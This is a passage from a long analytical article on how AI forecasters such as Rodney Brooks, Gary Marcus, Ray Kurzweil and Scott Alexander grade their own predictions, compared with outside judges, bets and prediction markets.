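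Brooks did not apply the loose definition of self-driving to his 2032 prediction. He wrote that when something had not happened in the way everyone had promised, "I do want to claim accuracy". He also counted nine self-driving predictions as still undecided, and this one is not among the nine that fit his description. He seems to regard it as settled, almost six years early. The strict definition would leave it open and the loose one would make it wrong, so neither supports settling it in his favour now.

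### The next big thing

One of Brooks's grades in his robotics and AI table is also contested, and his earlier writing counts against him. In 2018 he predicted that the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would come no earlier than 2023 but by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and had published papers about it, and that claims to the title before 2023 would not pan out.

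His annual comments record how his view of the candidates changed:

- In January 2021 he saw no real candidates.
- In January 2022 he named transformers, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning, but wrote that all of them seemed to be derivatives of deep learning.
- In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he thought many people were converging on neurosymbolic AI, the hybrid approach that Marcus favours.
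- In January 2024 he wrote that the next big thing was "clearly" large language models, and marked the prediction as fulfilled.

New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes his explanation of that grade. Brooks recalled predicting that somebody was already working on the next big thing, though he didn't know what it would be. He considers the prediction confirmed because *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. He says he was lucky with the date, since ChatGPT was in the public mind by December 2022 but, in his view, did not become the big thing until 2023.

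The difficulty is the phrase "beyond deep learning". sashank_1509 called the prediction "clearly false" because a language model is deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks's own descriptions support that point. In 2025 he explained that a transformer consists of many layers of simple artificial neurons, and in 2026 he wrote that language models are built on top of deep networks, with many more layers. When he restated the prediction in 2026, he called it a forecast of "something new and big" and left out any mention of deep learning.

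"Beyond" could also mean "after". In 2022 Brooks said the prediction was about what would replace deep learning as "the go to hot topic in AI". Language models became that topic, and people now talk about them much more than about deep learning in general. Brooks was right on that reading, which he published before ChatGPT existed.

But a few sentences later in the same post, he wrote that if the field produced only derivatives of deep learning, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". He counted the transformer among those derivatives and mentioned the hype about large language models based on it. Two years later he gave himself a good grade for that same outcome. Auditors rarely find an earlier text that addresses the eventual outcome so directly.

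Brooks's best defence is that he underestimated how important transformers would become, and that a technology can develop from deep learning and still be new. That is reasonable, but it changes what he counts as a new technology, and in his comments since 2024 he does not mention the bad grade he had promised himself. He deserves partial credit for expecting a major shift in roughly the right years. A strict grader would not mark the prediction wrong yet, because the deadline is the end of 2027. If nothing outside deep learning is generally accepted by then, Brooks will have been too optimistic.

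Brooks had stretched a related prediction before, that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he marked it as fulfilled because *The Economist* and some other outlets had accepted that deep learning was oversold. Saying that deep learning was oversold is a weaker claim than saying its era was over, and its biggest successes were still to come.

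### What Brooks conceded and what he closed

The January 2026 scorecard has a section about Bitcoin called "What I Nearly Got Wrong". At the end of 2017, when one bitcoin cost about $14,000, Brooks almost predicted when the price would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. The story is a sensible warning about forecasting outside one's field, but it does not affect any of the grades.

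In the next section, Brooks admits that use of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew far faster than he expected. It had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later. But again he had made no specific prediction about it, so the miss is not marked in red.

His July 2026 post retired the long tables from the annual review. Brooks will still mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up, and he counts 19 as undecided, including five that he does not expect to come true before 2050. He also decided seven others early:

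| Prediction | Date | Early verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 large US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| Robots in use carry parcels from the van into the house | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
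| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Too optimistic |

Most of these early verdicts look safe. Electric cars, for example, made up less than 8.5 percent of US sales in 2025 and could hardly reach 30 percent in 2026. Still, closing a "no earlier than" prediction early removes the only period in which it could fail. Brooks was also careless about the last entry. He said that unexpected events guaranteed both spaceflight predictions were correct, then explained that Blue Origin had paused its tourist flights for two years, and concluded that he had been too optimistic.

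Brooks now considers two of his later predictions, about people living on Mars, wildly optimistic. But because he wrote "no earlier than", he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. That label would also describe many of his green marks more precisely.

Brooks will now give more attention to five predictions he made in March 2025 about the following decade. They concern quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural computation and language models. He says they are about whether things will happen by 2036, not when. This makes them harder to audit than the old list. One says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and two graders watching the same robot fold a shirt could disagree about whether that word applies.

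Brooks's new prediction about self-driving cars is that Waymo and Zoox will determine whether the technology succeeds in the United States, and that "no one else matters". He names the rate of human intervention as the key measure because it will determine profits. In the 2026 thread, porphyra thought this dismissed Tesla too quickly, since people had seen its cars driving around Austin with nobody inside. TrainedMonkey doubted that intervention was the largest cost, and ranked it below the price of the vehicles and their maintenance. Brooks notes that the companies do not advertise how often their cars need help, so a grader in 2036 may not have the number that the prediction depends on.

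The most useful correction in that thread was about quantum computers. Brooks had written that the largest number anyone had factored on a real quantum computer by late 2024 was 35 bits long, which would allow numbers up to about 34 billion. A commenter called Strilanc checked the paper Brooks cited and found that the limit was the number 35 itself, which is six bits long. The mistake greatly overstated what quantum computers could do, so correcting it helps Brooks's argument that they will not soon replace ordinary ones. Several commenters wanted him to move his predictions to a forecasting platform. He would also benefit from having somebody check his facts before he publishes.

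## Leaving the verdict to judges and forecasters: the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has agreed to let other people judge at least one of his forecasts. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years there. It lists ten tasks, and the bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the result, and the judges may consult anybody they like and take months to decide.

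Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Brundage as expecting "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

### Ten tasks and their loose words

The tasks come from tests of AGI that Marcus had proposed. He and Brundage dropped the physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet would not depend on progress in robot hardware.

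| Task | Words that still need judgment |
|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film and follow it | "know when to laugh" |
| Read a new mainstream novel and answer questions about it | "reliably", "clear to ordinary people" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | "engaging", "obvious hallucinations" |
| Learn a new video game in minutes or hours | "almost any", "master the basics" |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | "cogent", "persuasive" |
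| Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain-language description | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | "Pulitzer-caliber", "little or no human involvement" |
| Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber", "little or no human involvement" |
| Make scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting", "Nobel-caliber", "little or no human involvement" |
| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | "arbitrary" |

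The first four tasks are supposed to be within reach of ordinary adults, the next two need an expert, and the last four would be hard for even the most proficient people. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two. If AI can't write either a prize-worthy book or a prize-worthy screenplay, it has to do all eight of the other tasks. Even with an independent 90 percent chance at each, it would manage all eight only about 43 percent of the time.

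Several readers thought this made the bet too easy for Marcus, and one told him he had "probably got a good deal". Hardly anybody writes Pulitzer-winning books, so an AI could fail to write one and still match most people at most things. Another reader thought the writing tasks might be feasible if judges read AI and human work without knowing which was which. That would be a clearer test than asking a panel whether a manuscript deserves a Pulitzer.

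Readers also found gaps in the easier-looking tasks. One pointed out that the terms don't address repeatability, since a system that usually invents cases might still produce one clean legal brief by luck. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating-system kernel or something far simpler, and that some programming languages express much more logic per line than others.

An exchange about the film task showed how two judges could grade the same answer differently. A reader said that people still disagree about whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, and wondered what an AI should answer. Marcus replied that, if he were a judge, he would accept "hard to say" with some considerations on each side. Someone else thought the answer was obvious, because the killer looks at the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, and wrote that an AI that missed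 this was "certainly not AGI".

The judges also have to decide what would have been possible, because the bet is about whether a task is technically feasible on a modest budget. Marcus and Brundage put that budget at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This keeps Brundage from losing merely because no company wanted to build a system that writes obituaries. But if nobody has tried a task, the judges must predict how a system would have done, and they may disagree about that as much as Marcus and Brundage do. They must also decide how general the winning systems are, since the terms rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task.

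The two men named no judges in their post. The best time to choose them was at the start, when neither man could tell whom a particular judge would favour. By 2028 every plausible judge will probably have a public opinion about the latest models, and each man will have a reason to reject those who disagree with him.

### Amending a bet in the open

Marcus and Brundage have amended two of the tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. This lets judges compare an AI's work with real examples, but it also makes the task harder. Few ordinary adults could write a *Times* obituary, though the post still lists this among the things one might expect of them.

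The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about the challenge's structure and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. Proofs often rely on results from other papers, and a computer can't check a proof until somebody has formalised those results too. Under the new terms, judges will use only proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone could connect to those libraries by reading no more than N additional pages. N is still to be announced. The AI must formalise 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

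This makes the papers easier but leaves the scoring severe. If a system succeeds on each paper with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = p²⁰

An AI that succeeds on 95 percent of papers has only a 36 percent chance of passing the bet's test, and it needs a success rate of about 96.6 percent for an even chance. Manifold's *Gary Marcus benchmark #5*, a prediction market on an earlier version of the same task, resolves yes if an AI can convert 75 percent of the mathematics proofs posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2029. An AI with that success rate would pass the bet's test about three times in a thousand. But the market's papers may be harder, because they don't have to build on existing libraries.

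Marcus and Brundage both accepted new wording for a task after making the bet but long before the deadline, and readers can compare it with the old. That distinguishes the change from the reinterpretation that critics object to in self-grades. The mathematics change also favours Brundage, so Marcus was not helping himself. Brooks, by contrast, announced alone, a year after making his prediction, that remote operation disqualified a driverless taxi. Marcus excluded chipmakers from his 2024 profit forecast only after the year was over.

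Even an agreed amendment can cause trouble if it comes late. Suppose an AI tested in autumn 2027 can handle papers that need 20 pages of background reading but not papers that need 50. Setting N, the number of pages, would then decide the winner. Marcus and Brundage could avoid this by fixing N now.

### What the odds imply

At odds of 10:1, Brundage risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, so he needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average, while Marcus needs only about 9 percent. According to the post, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not be read as a sign that Marcus lacked confidence.

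Forecasters thought Brundage had made a poor bet. In early January 2025, 54 people on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, which made his side of the bet worth about $16,260 on average (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000). But neither man has much money at stake, because each has pledged to donate his own sum whoever wins. The loser gives up only some reputation and the choice of charity.

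The 83 percent forecast is now almost two years old and predates most of the evidence about these tasks, so it reflects only how the bet looked at the start. Even then, the same site's forecasters thought the individual tasks were achievable, giving AI a 99 percent chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90 percent chance of converting arbitrary proofs by then. Marcus was the favourite because Brundage needed AI to do eight tasks, and to do them two years earlier.

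Newer odds come from Manifold, where people bet with play money, and they concern single tasks with a deadline at the end of 2029:

- In April 2025, Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* stood at 96 percent.
- In July 2025, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* stood at 80 percent. Its creator added "reasonably" because they considered "bug-free" silly and impossible to test.
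- In May 2026, the market on mathematical proofs stood at 83 percent.

In all three, the creator promised to judge the result personally, "not Gary Marcus". Marcus therefore doesn't grade himself, but the verdict still rests with one person, who has rewritten two of the three tests. The odds can't be applied directly to the bet, because its deadline is two years earlier and a judge may insist on the original wording.

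### How many tasks has AI solved?

Marcus has been keeping his own count while the bet runs. In December 2025, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks "(or maybe any)". Taylor similarly credited AI with the reading task at most. Traders on Manifold had been less sure that Marcus would be right, and in September 2025 they put the chance that AI would solve more than four tasks that year at 28 percent.

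On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through the tasks, so readers can't tell which ones he thought were close. He was also counting what AI "has solved", whereas the judges must count what it could do at a reasonable cost. The difference matters a lot for mathematics and programming.

The mathematics task is probably the closest to completion. In August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) described ten problems that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved. None had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. OpenAI published versions of the results in Lean, the proof-checking language, and put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The bet's budget would allow about $50,000 of computing for each of the 20 papers. But OpenAI was formalising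 its own model's results, while the bet requires proofs from the published literature, in fields that the judges choose. Nobody is known to have run the 20-paper test, although someone could before the deadline.

In programming, AI can already handle projects of the required size. Epoch AI runs a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit originally written in about 16,000 lines of code. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI thinks the same work would take an unaided engineer two to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the same model led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56 percent, and that one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human involvement.

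These results show that size is no longer the obstacle, but they don't settle whether the code meets the "reliably" and "bug-free" conditions. A solve rate of 56 percent isn't reliable by most people's standards, though newer models may well do better. Rebuilding an existing program is also easier to specify than building what a non-expert customer asks for, and the model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found some evidence against the worry about training data, because models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorised and failed on some they had.

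*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, shows how much the word "reliably" matters. It describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

The evidence on video games is mixed. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months of play, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours. Both games are decades old and have many online guides, so they are poor examples of the "new" games the task requires. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it is recent. With software built specially for the game, AI agents won six of ten attempts at the basic difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher. That may count as mastering the basics of one game, but the task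 covers almost any game.

Outsiders have been most willing to credit AI with the novel-reading task. The film task is similar but adds pictures, sound and a sense of humour, and it has no comparably direct public test. Legal briefs and obituaries also lack one. Many models could write an acceptable brief or obituary, so the verdict on those tasks will depend on whether the judges want one good document or many in a row with no invented facts. Marcus still considers invented facts a major difference between machines and people.

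The books and screenplays look furthest away. Planned Obsolescence, which generally describes AI's progress as impressive, remarked in August 2026 on "how poor AI agents' writing still is". Literary quality can improve quickly, but it would have to improve a great deal in thirteen months to satisfy a panel that reads "Pulitzer-caliber" strictly.

Scientific discovery is the hardest task to grade, because AI has done extraordinary things that may not fit the task's wording. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a judge has to decide whether a proof counts as a "scientific discovery" at all. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is surely an achievement of Nobel standard, but Alpöge guided Claude for months, which is hard to call little human involvement. OpenAI's ten results may have needed less help, though Willison wanted to see the prompts, and it is less clear that any of them was paradigm-shifting.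 Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Those failures hardly matter for this task, since a few great discoveries would be enough, whereas a single failure would decide the 20-paper test.

A generous judge in December 2026 might accept the tasks involving novels, mathematics and programming as completed, and think several others within reach. A strict judge might, like Marcus, accept none. The bet is still open, and Brundage, who needs eight, is well behind on either view, but AI has improved fastest in the areas where the tasks are easiest to check.

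A bet can end without a panel if one side concedes, as Litt did. In 2025 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu bet him that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at a cost of $100,000 or less each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded a bet about AI writing a paper for a prestigious journal, less than a year and a half after making it. The same month, Planned Obsolescence marked its own similar prediction "ambiguous", because several people doubted that AI agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Marcus and Brundage could likewise concede individual tasks that are no longer in doubt and leave the rest to the judges.

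### Markets on Marcus's predictions for 2029

Marcus has also made nine predictions about AI in 2029. A user of Manifold turned them into a market, which had these odds in September 2025 and March 2026:

| Prediction for 2029 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China are basically tied in language models | 17% | 22% |
| Pure language models still hallucinate | 88% | 67% |
| Pure language models still make stupid errors | 48% | 50% |
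| Profit margins on language models are slim | 37% | 50% |
| Human experts still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 81% | 76% |
| Some occupations of 2025 no longer exist | 87% | 90% |
| Driverless taxis are common, but in under half of the world's major cities | 72% | 59% |
| Specialised models still beat general chatbots in many domains | 90% | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over five feet tall are still demos | 36% | 32% |

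The March column adds up to an expected score of about 5.3 out of nine. Marcus's list for 2025 had no such baseline. If he gets eight of these nine right, he will have clearly beaten the traders. However, the baseline is rough because only 16 people had traded by March 2026, so one confident person could have moved a price a long way. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) cites a comparison in which Manifold was less accurate than other platforms on questions they shared, but still well calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time.

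The market's creator plans to follow "general consensus" rather than Marcus's own verdicts, and promised not to bet because that rule was so loosely defined. When another user suggested stricter criteria, the creator replied that the alternatives seemed worse. The creator distrusted forecasters who score themselves, was reluctant to have a language model judge a market about whether language models make mistakes, and objected that a poll of traders would let people vote on their own winnings. The creator expected most of the answers to be obvious, and could accept vague rules because only "internet points" were at stake.

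General consensus may be enough to settle some of the predictions, but it is hardest to find on the disputed ones, where a grader most needs it. After 2024, people generally agreed that models still hallucinated, so grading that prediction required no careful rule. They didn't agree on whether reasoning models were a massive advance, and a grader relying on general consensus would have reached a different answer on LessWrong than among Marcus's subscribers. The phrase "pure language models" is likely to cause a similar argument. Marcus regards a model that runs computer code as a hybrid, and many of his critics don't. If every major chatbot runs code by 2029, the two sides may not agree on which system to test.

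Exact rules also have a drawback, because a forecaster who understood what would happen can lose on a technicality in the resolution criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction market users have coined the word "rulescuck" for such a person.

Some market creators deliberately return to self-grading. *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, a Manifold market on one of *Forbes* writer Rob Toews's predictions for 2026, was set to resolve according to Toews's own verdict even if everyone else disagreed. Because the market's creator had no control over the result, they were free to bet. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* used the same rule for another set of forecasts, with a language model to grade them if the forecasters never did. Traders in such a market have to predict both what will happen and how generously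 the forecaster will grade the prediction. If Manifold had run one on Marcus's list for 2024, the correct price for all seven predictions would have been close to 100 percent.

Marcus should get another outside verdict well before the panel meets. He has a bet with Nathan Young about Waymo and Tesla robotaxis. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) closes on 31 December 2026 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 March 2027. In June 2025, eight forecasters gave Marcus a 65.6 percent chance of winning, Young 26.5 percent, and some other outcome 8 percent.

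## How people who are not skeptics grade themselves

Marcus gave his 2024 list of predictions 100 percent, and Habryka gave it 46 percent. If skeptics grade themselves unusually generously, people who expect rapid progress should have smaller gaps between the grades they give themselves and the grades others give them. The best-documented case among them is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who believes that computing and other information technologies improve at a predictable, exponential rate.

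### Ray Kurzweil's 86 percent

In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him 127 out of 147, or 86 percent.

Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" to mean that a prediction came true late. He argued that his book dated its predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, not by a year or two. His example was his bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If a computer passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor will win the money, but thinks his own vision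 of the future will still have been essentially correct. This is again the defence of being wrong only about timing. But Kurzweil reported the 12 late predictions separately, so a stricter reader can leave them out of the correct total and get 78 percent.

His readings of ordinary words are harder to correct for. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on a desk, and expected multicore processors to make up the difference. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but also cited a forecast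 that chips made with one leading stacking method would have 6 percent of the market by 2015.

The science journalist John Rennie criticized such defences in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had complained about "myopic interpretations" of his words but relied on exact wording when it helped him. For example, he defended a prediction about glasses that project images into the eye by saying he had never claimed they would be common.

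Rennie also reported that in January 2010 Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 percent) correct or essentially correct. By October he was counting 147, and his score had dropped by eight points. He may have reconsidered some verdicts, but a forecaster who decides how to divide his text into predictions can also change his score without changing any verdict.

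Kurzweil made the January count in reply to Michael Anissimov, a blogger who seemed to admire him but had listed seven of his predictions that looked wrong. Kurzweil reasonably objected that seven failures picked from more than a hundred predictions are weak evidence about the whole list. The obvious answer was for outsiders to grade every prediction.

### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, organised such an audit and published the results in January 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, producing 531 ratings on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, added 204 ratings.

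| Verdict | Kurzweil | Nine volunteers | Youtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or true and weakly true | 86% | 42% | 30% |
| Partly correct, or cannot decide | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Wrong, or false and weakly false | 2% | 46% | 57% |

Armstrong's instructions affected these results in both directions. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 could come true as late as 2011. That should have made many of the "essentially correct" ones count as true. But he also told the volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt, and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words like "many" or "routinely", whereas Kurzweil had usually chosen the most favourable reading. The instructions can't easily explain the whole gap, though. Even if every "cannot decide" had been a "true", the nine volunteers would have rated only 54 percent of the predictions true, and the Youtopia group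 43 percent.

It is less clear how much the volunteers agreed with each other. The two groups were 12 points apart on the share of statements they judged true. A LessWrong reader who looked at the raw data thought the Youtopia volunteers agreed fairly well on the 33 statements that two of them had rated, and that the nine other volunteers disagreed more. The reader called this only a first impression.

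Other readers suggested reasons why the volunteers might have been too harsh. The volunteers might not have known about the newest products, while Kurzweil, who follows technology closely, might have thought those products were more widespread than they were. One reader thought the disagreement was partly about vocabulary, because Kurzweil seemed to use "common" to mean that something was on sale and "typical" to mean that it was unsurprising.

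Splitting the text into statements also produced some odd results. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered whether the second half deserved any credit. It counted as a success because Armstrong had told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions. Kurzweil's outside score may be too generous in this respect.

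Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That distinction matters for Marcus too, since someone can forecast fairly well and still grade himself badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's book among five case studies of how to judge AI forecasts.

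In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. The 34 volunteers, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who later graded Marcus's predictions, returned 3,078 ratings. About 24 percent of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and half were plain "false".

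Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. On this scale, 0 means everyone gave the same answer, about 1.4 means the answers were spread evenly, and 2 means half the volunteers said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, so the volunteers agreed moderately. They were unanimous on only five statements, all false and all about simulated presence or touch. They disagreed most on whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue".

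Some grades depended on the cut-off date. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote. One reader noticed that both predictions were false in 2019 and true in 2020, and attributed the change to a pandemic rather than to people coming to prefer the technology. These later results measure Kurzweil's forecasting, not his self-grading, because he wrote his 2010 essay nine years before the predictions came due.

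### Scott Alexander wins a bet twice

In June 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that he expected the main weakness of image generators to disappear with "a few months of future research". The generators were poor at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought a system would need a real internal model of the world to get this right, and the two bet $100.

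Their terms were unusually clear. They wrote five prompts and allowed a model ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model produced at least one image correct "in every particular" for three of the five prompts. If they disagreed, Gwern, the writer who later called Brooks's complaints about Waymo absurd, would judge.

Three months later, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He passed its pictures of a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The farmer was a robot in a small hat, but Alexander was "prepared to give it a break" because the original bet had not asked for a robot farmer. In the same post, he failed DALL-E 2 on that prompt because its farmer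 stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

Readers protested, and Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI systems, asked ten of its workers to check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or wasn't attached to the animal. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

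Surge AI also showed workers the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. This is a good test for charitable resolution, because someone who knows that a picture is supposed to contain a farmer can interpret a robot with a hat as one.

Surge AI thought the bet should continue, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025. Outsiders then made the opposite mistake by overestimating how soon a strict judge would be satisfied. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) left the decision to Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI. The community forecast a 90 percent chance of a win, but the question resolved "no". Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, and Chen passed the better one on only two prompts.

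In December 2024 a LessWrong reader gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander later scored a set of images from the same model three out of five, which would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen and left the bet open. On 1 June 2025 a version of ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, though this didn't affect the result.

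Alexander had been accused of the same thing as Marcus but answered differently. He let outsiders overrule him before the bet ended, and in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) he wrote that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models. He had also agreed on prompts, a threshold and a judge in advance, which made it much easier to show that he had been wrong than it was with Marcus's less definite list for 2024.

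But Alexander also did not grade his original remark about "a few months of future research," which he quoted in his second post. By his own later grades, no model reached three out of five until late 2024, well over two years after that remark. He won the bet, which gave him three years, but the forecast that started the argument was much too optimistic.

### A record with 23 misses

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. Through the 2026 edition, the report lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. The success rate is 48 percent counting only full hits, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits.

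The authors admit that they grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They publish a one-line reason for every verdict, which Goldblatt's audit of Marcus lacked. They also don't excuse predictions that came true late, as Kurzweil did for 12 of his. In 2018 they forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. Chips were central to American export controls by 2022, but the authors still count the forecast as a miss because it covered only one year.

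The published reasons also make it possible to find verdicts that look too generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* includes the full list, and at least four of the hits are doubtful:

- The authors predicted that small hybrid models would match the best image-recognition score, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cite scored 89.53 percent and had about a fifth of the parameters.
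- They predicted that agents using a new type of world model would surpass human performance in rich game environments. Their evidence is that two systems "make progress in this direction".
- They predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. They cite a song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
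- They predicted that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running AI models. A note beside the verdict says that the 2024 edition had "broadened" the wording, although the authors also say they never edit a forecast after publication.

Turning all four into misses would lower the half-credit score from 57 to 51 percent. That six-point drop is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the score from Armstrong's first group of volunteers. However, only one reader checked the hits, and a full regrade would also have to look for misses that were graded too harshly.

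Mowshowitz went through the ten verdicts published in 2025, which included five full hits, and called the authors' score "tough but fair". He thought there was a case for also counting as a full hit the forecast that early enforcement of the EU's AI law would be softer than expected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Armstrong's co-authors, said he would not have held it against the authors if they had claimed seven or eight out of ten. Mowshowitz agreed that they could have got away with seven, but said he would have marked them down for trying.

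A low score isn't necessarily an honest one, because it also depends on how hard the questions were. The authors say they prefer unlikely events, and many of their forecasts name a specific deal, benchmark or sum of money. But they have also made safe predictions, such as one in 2019 that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. Waymo drove the most among the companies they cite, at 1.45 million miles. The limit was about ten times that, too high to test anything. Marcus's prediction that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce has the same fault.

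### When somebody else has written the questions

AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave participants less room to grade themselves generously, because its organisers wrote the questions and decided the answers. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 participants, most of whom had some experience in AI. As a group they were not skeptics, since half of the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

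| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
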